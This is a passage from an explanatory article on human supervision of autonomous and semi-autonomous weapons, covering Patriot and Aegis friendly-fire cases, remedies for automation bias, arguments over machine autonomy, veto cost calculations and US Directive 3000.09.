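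The limits also have to keep civilians out of danger when the drone stays within them. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly limited to a specific destination and a narrow type of target, but the destination was a gas station in a city.

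## What makes human supervision work better?

Militaries can train crews differently, change how units use a weapon, redesign the screens, keep operators alert, or set limits before launch on what the weapon can do. The best-controlled experiments on these remedies used people who were not operating weapons. Armies have also made changes with real crews, but have seldom published figures on whether they worked.

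### Training and certification

In October 2004, John Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory made two main recommendations in response to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They wanted the Army to redefine the operators' role so that people could actually oversee engagements, and to reconsider how much expertise the job required. The Defense Science Board agreed and added that crews should train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

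*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compares how long people prepared for similar jobs.

| Job | Preparation before qualifying |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

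The longer periods include supervised work as well as courses. Israeli operators also took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed automatically came off alert duty. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that becoming even an entry-level expert in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. They don't claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers trained for the right length of time, and they didn't compare error rates, so the table can't show how many mistakes longer training would prevent.

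They also wanted training to use deliberate practice, in which an expert watches the trainee, explains mistakes straight away and has the trainee repeat whatever went badly. Much of the training they saw in Army units was closer to free play, in which a crew ran through a scenario without close supervision.

Hawley's team and the Air Defense School later built a demonstration course around deliberate practice and tried it on members of an operational Patriot unit. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley reports positive results for both the training's effectiveness and how people received it. He gives no scores, and his team had helped design the course. But most of the other remedies have had no trial with real weapon operators.

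The Army adopted some of the team's ideas. According to Hawley's 2017 account, it had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors also taught operators how to query the computer to check its label for a track. Units could buy extra training equipment.

But the Army had not made training much longer or adopted the new teaching methods, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In later software tests, friendly-fire errors were most likely when events departed from the script. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, concluded from one of these tests that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

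The best figures on training still come from Skitka's study, in which a single session reduced students' errors of commission. The study provides little evidence about how long that benefit would last in a Patriot crew.

Even good training can't cover every fault, because instructors can't simulate one that nobody has discovered. Once they add a known fault to a scenario, trainees may learn it as another routine. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because people recognize it and start to game it.

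Hawley and colleagues would like operators to learn when to trust the system, rather than trust or distrust it in general. A crew might rely on its labels for ballistic missiles but check its labels for aircraft descending towards a friendly base. Developers would have to test the system until it fails and tell crews honestly what they found. Hawley and colleagues are unsure whether even well-prepared operators could make the right judgement in time.

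### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify a target and fire at it automatically unless a person stops them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services used these similar systems.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
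|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Favoured decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | The computer could do it automatically | Several qualified sailors took part, and could do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills; crews learned to trust the system | Warned that parts of the system were prone to failure |

Aegis also let crews automate some steps separately. One setting sent friend-or-foe queries within a chosen area, another assigned identities to tracks, and a third removed false tracks from causes such as weather. A crew could use the computer for tedious work without letting it fire. Hawley, by contrast, describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

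People have more reason to look for failures when their organization expects the machine to fail, and the Navy's staffing gave more people a chance to look. But adding people doesn't guarantee a better check. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did not do significantly better than students working alone, and the USS Vincennes had a full crew when it shot down an airliner.

Kahn and colleagues accept that neither approach prevents every accident. They treat the Vincennes incident as a case of people failing to trust a machine that had identified the aircraft as civilian. The official inquiry doesn't support that description of what Aegis did, so the case is weaker evidence about the dangers of distrust than they suggest.

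A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty and told them to get other aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But it dropped this caution if time was short and no correct reply came: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew that followed this rule would have taken silence to mean an enemy, as did the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado.

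Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If so, changing the default mode would not have been enough unless what crews had learned to believe also changed.

The comparison covers only two services and a handful of accidents, and ships and land batteries face different threats. It is good evidence that organizations influence how operators behave, but it can't show which approach leads to fewer wrongful attacks. After the Vincennes incident, the Navy spent more than ten years on research and concluded that Aegis operators needed practice adapting to ambiguous situations and that crews should train together aboard ship.

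Hawley and colleagues recommend learning from air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which manage dangerous work with few accidents. These organizations study near misses as warnings and let the most expert person decide, regardless of rank. An air traffic manager told Hawley's team that 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents each working day. If Patriot units recorded near misses as carefully, they could count how many wrongful engagements operators stopped, a figure that is now missing.

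### Answering before the machine does

Another remedy is to make operators judge the target before they see the computer's label.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea and two milder versions on 199 people online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

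| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after an answer, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

People who were made to pause followed wrong suggestions a quarter less often than people who saw the suggestion at once, and were as accurate overall. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. The benefit also looked smaller on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. There, people who paused followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time instead of 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

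The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the advice works better than waiting. Swaroop's puzzle experiment gives more direct support for answering first when time is short. The West Point experiment can't show whether answering first helps, because Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first.

When software recommends targets, an officer could look at a recent satellite image and say what the building is before the software displays its own label. Any disagreement could trigger a second review. This would take extra time on every target, including the many that the software gets right. It also wouldn't work if the screen showed only the software's conclusion, because the officer would have nothing to judge.

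An air-defence crew could form its own view from a track's height and speed if it had a minute. With six seconds, it probably wouldn't have time both to form that view and to stop the shot.

### Explanations, confidence figures and modes

Designers can also show the crew why the computer chose a label. A crew told only that an aircraft is hostile has to accept or reject the label as a whole. If the screen also shows the reasons, such as that the aircraft is descending and hasn't answered a query, the crew can check the descent and remember that a broken transponder would also explain the lack of an answer.

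Puscas warns that explanations can also persuade people who ought to check further, reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, or overwhelm a busy operator with detail. Romeo and Conti's findings are consistent with this, although explanations did lead to more thoughtful evaluation in the Israeli targeting experiments. An explanation probably helps most when the operator can compare it with evidence the computer hasn't already interpreted.

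Puscas asks what an operator should do with a confidence figure, such as an 87% probability that a target is legitimate. The operator must still judge whether 87% is enough to fire and what the other 13% might be. Designers must also decide whether to present this as 87% certainty or 13% uncertainty, which may affect how people react.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell people how confident a system is. Puscas cites research in which information about a system's uncertainty helped people perform better, including when they had to take over from it. In the meal experiment, telling people how confident the AI was on questions where it was unsure made no significant difference.

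More warnings can make human supervision worse. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the pilots received so many alerts that they struggled to understand what was happening.

Operators also need to know what the weapon will do next. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, an on-screen warning that a readied launcher would fire without further approval might have prevented the order.

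The Army's solution was a feature called Weapon Safe. While it is on, Patriot cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents, which puts a person back in the loop. According to Armed Forces Journal, it has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without that workaround's drawbacks.

Hawley doesn't report whether Weapon Safe has reduced wrongful engagements. Weapon Safe can't help an operator who approves the wrong shot, and a crew may have to turn it off when ballistic missiles arrive too quickly. His team was mildly surprised by how much extra training each design change required.

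### Keeping a supervisor alert

Puscas notes that some people are better than others at watching a system for a long time, but that even well-chosen and well-trained people make more errors as the hours pass. Mackworth's results support shorter watches, but each new operator has to learn what is happening in the airspace, and changing over during an attack would be dangerous. Rest also does not solve the problem of divided attention seen in the 1993 flight experiment.

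In another method, airport software inserts a picture of a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards. As a result, screeners see threats more often, and supervisors learn who is missing them.

Suppose an air-defence computer mislabels one track in 1,000 and a crew watches 100 tracks a night. The crew will encounter a real error about once every ten nights. If software plants five false labels a night, the crew will encounter about 51 errors every ten nights instead of one. If the crew catches 35 of the 50 planted errors, commanders can estimate that it catches about 70% of errors of that kind, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

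The evidence that planting errors in a reliable system would keep a weapon crew alert is indirect. In the 1993 experiment, varying the system's reliability seemed to keep people checking it, but the researchers did not plant errors in a reliable system. Surprises in Patriot training scenarios are similar, but the crew knows it is training.

Planting errors on a live weapon also creates a danger that planting them on an X-ray machine doesn't, because a false hostile track could lead to a real launch. Engineers would have to make sure that the weapon couldn't fire at it. Operators might also dismiss a real missile as a test, or veto correct attacks because they expected mistakes. It would be safer to add known wrong targets to a decision-support system's list and, before the list reached the people planning strikes, remove any that an officer had approved.

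Planted errors must also resemble the ones the system will make. Hawley and colleagues point out that the 2003 failures were examples of a wider class, and future failures may look different. A crew could catch every planted error involving an airliner and still miss a new kind of decoy.

Giving some tasks back to operators keeps them involved and lets them practise. They could, for example, identify every tenth track by hand or run the whole system manually during a quiet hour. Puscas suggests introducing autonomous functions gradually, so that operators understand the system and learn when to go back to manual control.

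Each handover is another chance for confusion, though. Puscas describes research on drivers who crashed because they thought their car was more automated than it was at that moment. The same mistake in a missile battery could leave nobody checking tracks because the crew believes the computer is doing it.

Machines can also monitor their supervisors, but people easily ignore warnings, as some drivers have. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that added more alerts and a feature that eventually suspended automatic steering for inattentive drivers. Four months later, American regulators began investigating the update, and its effectiveness was not yet clear, according to Kahn, Probasco and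 Kinoshita.

### Limits set before launch

The remedies so far all try to help someone notice a mistake in time. A commander can also limit the damage beforehand by restricting what kinds of target a weapon may attack, where, for how long, and how many times. The commander can think about these limits for hours, and the weapon then applies them at its own speed, even if the operator is asleep or an enemy has jammed the link.

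For limits on area and time, a rough estimate is:

expected wrongful attacks = civilian vehicles encountered per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × chance of mistaking each one for a target

Suppose a drone encounters three civilian vehicles per hour in each square kilometre and mistakes one in 100 for a military target. If it searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter six civilian vehicles, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.06. Searching 100 square kilometres for five hours raises those numbers to 1,500 and 15.

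A cap on the number of attacks limits the harm a drone can do even if its recognition software fails completely. If the drone must stop after two attacks until a person approves more, it can't make more than two wrongful attacks without that approval. But the rule would also stop it from attacking a third real tank, and a similar rule on an air-defence battery could leave people unprotected in a large missile attack.

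These limits depend on someone's prediction of what the weapon will meet. The people who set them can't foresee soldiers in the permitted area deciding to surrender, or an enemy making an ambulance route look like a supply line. The limits can also be wrong from the start, as Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that people record their decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive", which would govern an autonomous system while they can't communicate with it or intervene. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can record what treatment they want in case they later can't decide for themselves.

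A commander would draw up the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They would run the planned mission in simulation, slowing down a system that normally acts too fast for people to follow and speeding up one that does little for days. They would use the results to decide what the system may do, what it must not do and which events should change its behaviour. The commander would then sign the directive. The system would record its actions and send the record when contact resumed, and the team could then revise the directive for the next mission.

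Devitt's directive would cover failures to act as well as attacks. She asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel that finds a stranded boat should help the people aboard, even if doing so reveals its position.

The proposal gives commanders time to think, and a written record would make it easier to see what they had expected. But nobody has tested the proposal, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for it to work. The medical comparison is also weak because patients accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander who signs a directive mostly accepts risks to other people, who have no say in it.

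### Which remedies have the strongest evidence?

The remedies below are ranked by how well researchers have measured their effect on people's mistakes. Limits set before launch come last because their benefits are calculated and depend on the limits working as designed. They may still be the most useful remedy for a weapon that acts too fast for its supervisor, since all the others need someone to catch the error.

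| Remedy, strongest evidence first | Best evidence | Tested on weapon operators? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or answering before seeing the machine's answer | Controlled experiments with meals and imaginary medicines | No |
| Training people in how automation fails | Student experiment, plus a Patriot demonstration without published scores | Yes, in the demonstration |
| Explanations and confidence figures | Experiments with conflicting results | Partly; Israeli military personnel used a replica system |
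| Planted errors, rotation and returning tasks to people | Indirect evidence from laboratory studies of attention | Patriot training includes past failures, but Hawley gives no measured effect |
| Doctrine and staffing | Comparison of Patriot and Aegis | Real crews, but no controlled test |
| Requiring consent through Weapon Safe | The Army's use of it, without published error rates | In use, but effect unreported |
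| Limits and directives set before launch | Calculation and untested proposals | No |

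## Would less human involvement ever save lives?

Most of these remedies keep a person involved in each attack. Some scholars argue that civilians would sometimes be safer without that person, because soldiers kill out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and operators reject correct advice from machines. Some attacks also leave no time for a human decision.

### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects armed robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, even if the delay gets it destroyed. Its designers can leave out fear and anger and give it sensors that outperform human eyes. It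 can combine more information before firing than a person could in the same time.

Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He gives the USS Vincennes as an example. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some crimes.

Much of his evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

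These figures are disturbing, but they concern abuse and attitudes rather than mistaken attacks, so they can't show how many deaths a robot would prevent. Some of the benefits Arkin lists don't require autonomy. For example, a remotely piloted drone can wait too, because its crew is in no danger. And a robot without anger can still carry out the orders of an angry commander, who may define the enemy very broadly.

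Arkin is more cautious than some people who cite him. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he predicted that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people, "but not soon and not easily". He had in mind robots working alongside soldiers in narrow situations. His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, and he considered it a profound challenge to build a robot that could distinguish legitimate targets from people already out of the fight. He thought a ban was premature but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

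### Honest mistakes

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), focus more on mistakes than on crimes. They cite research that attributes nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghanistan war to human misidentification. In one case, American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass in an area where attacks had happened before. The women and girls were carrying the grass in their headscarves, so the soldiers mistook them for men and their sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and 17.

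According to Trabucco and Heller, any attacker, human or machine, would have had to recognize that the clothes were civilian, that nobody wore a fighter's emblem, that the group was cutting grass rather than building defences, and that the objects were sickles. Soldiers have particular trouble with such tasks. In experiments that Trabucco and Heller cite, people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy also tend to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile. A machine would not tire, and being armed would not make it more likely to identify something as a threat, but its training data could bias it in other ways.

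They also report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles (77%) lost in the 1991 Gulf War. That percentage is high partly because only eight were lost in other ways. Like the 18% figure for Patriot, it does not measure how often soldiers misidentified the friendly vehicles they saw.

Trabucco and Heller's evidence about machines is weaker. They cite PatScan, which reportedly identifies weapons with nearly 95% accuracy. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, point out that this figure comes from a company's promotional video for a security product meant to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody had systematically compared autonomous weapons with soldiers. They conclude only that machines will probably do better than soldiers eventually, in at least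 some situations.

In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) proposes that a military be allowed to use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state can show that the weapon would obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks machines may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea but may never meet it in close fighting in cities. He also warns that people sometimes disregard a machine's correct recommendations for no good reason, as experiments on algorithm aversion suggest. He therefore wants humans in the loop only when the machine can't be trusted.

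But whether a person should be able to overrule a machine depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on the machine's accuracy.

### When is a veto worth its cost?

In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, an operator who was right 90% of the time disputed 99 of the computer's correct labels and nine of its 10 wrong ones. Now suppose each label is a proposed attack.

An operator who vetoes every disputed attack therefore cancels 11 correct attacks for each wrong one prevented. This is worthwhile only if a wrong attack does more than 11 times as much harm as cancelling a correct one. In general:

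break-even ratio = correct attacks the operator disputes ÷ wrong attacks the operator disputes

The table applies the ratio of 11 to four situations, with invented numbers of deaths.

| Proposed target | Deaths if the attack is wrong | Expected deaths if a correct attack is cancelled | Harm ratio | Veto when in doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile heading for a barracks; might be a friendly fighter jet | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | No |
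| Missile heading for a barracks; might be an airliner | 200 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Suspected militant in a city, whom troops can probably find again | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | Yes |
| Man in a city who seems about to bomb a crowd | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | No |

The 0.05 means that a militant who escapes has a one in 20 chance of killing someone before troops find him again. The table leaves out bystanders. A strike in a city may kill them even if it hits the right person, which strengthens the case for a veto.

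Vetoes tend to make more sense for attacks on people in cities than for missile defence, because soldiers can often keep watching a suspect, while an incoming missile will soon hit. But the airliner and the bomber show that the setting alone doesn't determine whether a veto makes sense.

The strongest reason to let missile defences fire automatically is that human approval takes time. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and each approval takes six seconds, the operator can approve only 10 interceptions, and the other 10 missiles get through however good the operator's judgement is.

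When few tracks are hostile, the same computer may need a person to check it. With only 10 hostile tracks among the 1,000, the operator disputed about nine wrong attacks for every correct one, so the break-even ratio fell from 11 to about 0.11. At that ratio, the operator should veto when in doubt, even in the table's fighter-jet case. A battery might therefore fire automatically during a large missile raid but require approval when most nearby aircraft are friendly.

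Operators also don't have to veto every attack they doubt. If they vetoed only on clear evidence, they might cancel 1% of the correct attacks and half of the wrong ones. That would mean canceling about 10 correct attacks to prevent five wrong ones, a break-even ratio of about 2. Militaries that worry about needless vetoes could require stronger evidence for a veto without removing the operator.

### When the machine does worse than in tests

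If 10% of the computer's proposed attacks are wrong, rather than 1%, the operator disputes 90 correct attacks and 90 wrong ones out of 1,000, and the break-even ratio falls to 1. If 20% are wrong, it falls to about 0.44. But the conditions that confuse the computer may also confuse the operator. If 10% of the proposed attacks are wrong and the operator disputes 30% of the correct ones and only 70% of the wrong ones, the ratio is almost 4.

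A commander needs to know how accurate the machine is in the conditions of the war, and test scores can be a poor guide to that. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) reports that a program correctly classified 2,409 of 2,420 radar images, or 99.55%. But the program had only ten types of vehicle to choose from, and a real road carries many others. Test conditions may also differ little from training conditions. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses images from the same kind of test. Its training images show vehicles from an angle of 17 degrees, and its test images show the same individual vehicles from 15 degrees.

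The Pentagon's Project Maven, which applied AI to drone video, scored lower in the field. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that about a week after combat trials began in late 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Jack Shanahan, the general who led the project, said the location differed from the training data. There might be more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, so the team had to refine the software in the first five days, according to a 2017 post on the blog Deep Blue Horizon. The 80% figure measures how accurately the software labelled objects in video, so it doesn't mean a fifth of strikes would have hit the wrong target.

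The legal scholar Marta Bo argues that an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in new circumstances, which are common in war. Heller answers that the same is true of soldiers. No army can train them for every situation or expose them to a realistic fear of death, while a machine can train on far more scenarios because it doesn't need food or sleep. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares machines with an ideal soldier, but a state can't pass Heller's own test if nobody knows how accurate either the machines or the soldiers are.

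### People, machines and both together

A direct comparison would test people, machines, and people with machines on the same targets. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, a 2019 laboratory study, came close by having people search images for armed individuals with and without help from an automatic detector, and by testing the detector alone. The researchers counted how often people looked directly at an armed individual but judged them to be a friend. The detector did not reduce these errors among the participants who were better at spotting targets. The others may have made slightly fewer with its help, but that difference could have been due to chance.

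*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) examined which decisions a machine should refer to a person. The researchers measured how often 18 people correctly identified targets and how often they gave false alarms, with workloads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 tasks. A model that assumed 12 seconds per task predicted both rates fairly well. At that pace, a person can complete only ten tasks in one of the experiment's two-minute rounds, so 15 would be too many. The operator's 90% accuracy in the veto example could likewise fall if the computer referred too many attacks.

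Both experiments took place in laboratories. The Maven figure comes from combat trials but includes no comparison with people. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of people alone, machines alone and the two together in real combat. A military could collect the data by running a system alongside its crews without letting it fire, then checking which was right, although that is often hard to establish in war.

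### One fault in every copy

An average error rate can also hide the risk of many errors in a short time. Scharre suggested that a fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated its mistake many times, and the same could happen with any software that a military installs on many weapons.

Suppose 100 air-defence batteries each encounter one friendly aircraft a day. If human crews wrongly fire 2% of the time, independently of one another, they will destroy two aircraft a day on average and almost never more than 10. Now suppose the batteries are automatic and share a fault that makes them all fire on one day in 100. They will destroy one aircraft a day on average, half as many as the human crews, but they will destroy 100 on the day the fault appears. These figures are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

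If someone could halt all the batteries after the first 10 losses, the automatic system's average would fall to one aircraft every 10 days. This is a good argument for keeping a person on the loop even when the machine is more accurate than any crew. But the argument holds only if the mistakes are spread out enough for someone to notice and respond.

People can share faults too. Patriot crews had learned the same drills and the same trust in the system. Supporters of autonomy can also point out that engineers can correct every copy with one software update, while Heller argues that training people out of their biases in combat is almost impossible. But an update can introduce a new fault into every copy, so trying it on a few weapons first would be safer.

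### Enemies who adapt

Opponents will look for ways to fool a machine. Schwarz and Renic warn that deliberate tampering with data, or even small differences between the training data and what the sensors detect, could substantially change a weapon's behaviour. Trabucco and Heller discuss a simpler trick, in which insurgents hide their weapons so the machine takes them for civilians. They cite the reply that fighters have deceived human soldiers for centuries by posing as civilians.

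That reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal. A disguise that fools one copy of a program will probably fool the others until engineers change the program, whereas soldiers differ in what they notice. An enemy who captures a weapon could also test disguises on it.

Trabucco and Heller suggest restricting autonomous weapons to types of target that are unquestionably military. They say this would essentially guarantee that the weapons didn't break the rule against attacking civilians. This limit would help, but like any limit on target type, it fails when the software misidentifies something, and an enemy might try to cause such mistakes.

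### Should a machine decide a death?

Some critics would object even if the machine made fewer mistakes. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than soldiers. They still think a person should be able to intervene in each attack, because human dignity requires it.

Some scholars say that a machine can't understand the value of a life, so it treats the people it kills as objects. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argues that justice depends on human reason and can't be delegated to an automated process. Shany and Shereshevsky question both views because people program the weapon and send it into battle, and it isn't obvious why their decision differs morally from a soldier's decision to fire. Schwarz and Renic think it does differ, because people who program a weapon can't know exactly what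 it will do and so don't make the decision to kill at the moment it happens.

Shany and Shereshevsky base their own argument on soldiers' freedom to spare enemy fighters, whom the laws of war permit but don't oblige them to kill. They repeat George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War about an enemy soldier who ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because he now saw the man as a fellow human being rather than a "Fascist". An autonomous weapon that attacked every lawful target would have killed him.

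Heller objects that arguments of this kind would forbid autonomous weapons even if the weapons killed fewer civilians. He also points out that soldiers who feel compassion are subject to anger and bias too, and he doubts that sparing lawful targets makes war more humane overall. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will behave better an article of faith. Heller replies that their faith in people is just as much an article of faith, and that evidence could at least disprove his own view.

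Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that the argument would be weaker if engineers could program a weapon to show restraint. In effect, they raise the number of lives a machine must save before its use is justified, but they do not specify that number.

The argument from dignity has little force against missile defence, because an interceptor that hits a missile doesn't kill anyone. The argument is strongest for attacks on people, where the veto calculation also often favours human involvement. The argument and the calculation conflict when a machine has proved much better than soldiers at sparing civilians, or when waiting for a person to decide would let a bomber kill a crowd.

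Shany and Shereshevsky don't extend their argument to decision-support systems, because an officer who defers to the software can still refuse. That option may offer little protection to people on a target list. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds to decide whether to spare each one.

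## What do the rules require of the supervisor, and who answers when supervision fails?

An officer who approves 80 targets an hour still has legal duties to the people at each one. Under the laws of war, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out both duties. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

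The duty to cancel would be weak on its own, because it applies only when a reason to cancel becomes apparent, and a supervisor who doesn't look won't see one. The duty to verify helps, but only as far as verification is feasible. A supervisor with six seconds can check very little, so most of the duty falls on whoever decided to run the weapon in a mode that left so little time.

No treaty specifies how a person should supervise an autonomous weapon. The United States was the first country to adopt its own policy, in 2012, and the current version is Directive 3000.09 of January 2023.

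### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Most of the requirements in the Department of Defense directive apply to the people who design, test and buy a weapon, and fewer apply to its operator.

| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | How much judgment, whose, and at what stage |
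| Screens and controls | Trained operators must be able to understand them readily, see the system's status, and tell their own tasks from the system's | How much evidence about a target the screen must show |
| Activation and deactivation | Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | How quickly a command must take effect |
| Ending an engagement | The weapon must keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended; if it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator | How a weapon would detect its own mistake about a target |
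| Training | The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment | What share of wrong targets an operator has to catch |

Like other limits set before launch, the rule on ending engagements can't stop a drone whose software mistakes a bus for a tank.

The directive has no separate rule for a lost link, and mentions "communications degradation" and jamming only as possible causes of failure. The 2012 edition required that if an uncrewed vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon lost contact, the weapon would not select and attack targets that an authorized person had not already chosen. The 2023 edition omits this requirement, but under its definitions a weapon designed to start choosing its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous.

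Losing the link to its operator may change little for a weapon that is already autonomous. The directive lets the weapon continue an engagement that nobody can stop, as long as it can stay within its limits. If it can't, and it can't reach an operator, it must end the engagement.

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Before the second approval, they verify that training and equipment allow appropriate human judgment, that trained operators can understand the screens and switch functions off, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

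Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need this review, as long as they target equipment. The exemption, which seems to cover missile defences such as Patriot and Aegis, is understandable because militaries have used such systems for decades and need them to work quickly. But their supervisors have some of the shortest times to act, and what the screen shows as a missile may be a jet with two people aboard. The directive's requirements for testing, training and screens still apply to these weapons.

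### Does American policy require a human in the loop?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to take part in every decision to use lethal force, although senior officers have claimed that it does. Gregory Allen gives two examples from 2021 in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary on the directive's first edition. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that under Pentagon policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement. General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, thought the policy at the time matched his own view that a person had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another person. Allen points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the directive, and it doesn't appear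 in the 2023 edition either.

Because of his mistake, Pelini thought he couldn't develop autonomous defences that the policy allowed and even exempted from senior review. The same mistake matters more to civilians when lawmakers or voters make it, because those who believe that the rules guarantee human approval may see no need to ask for it.

When the Pentagon released the 2023 edition of the directive, Breaking Defense quoted an explanation that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may accurately describe current practice, but commanders could change the practice without violating the directive. The unpublished targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force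 to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

Outsiders can't easily find out how strictly the Pentagon applies the senior review. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through it. He took this as proof that the review was demanding, but it could also mean that developers kept their weapons in exempt categories. In 2023 the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

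The department issued a related set of guidelines, the "responsible AI" tenets, in a 2021 memo. They encourage real-time monitoring of AI after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, surveyed 10 officials from different AI projects at the department, some of which identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February.

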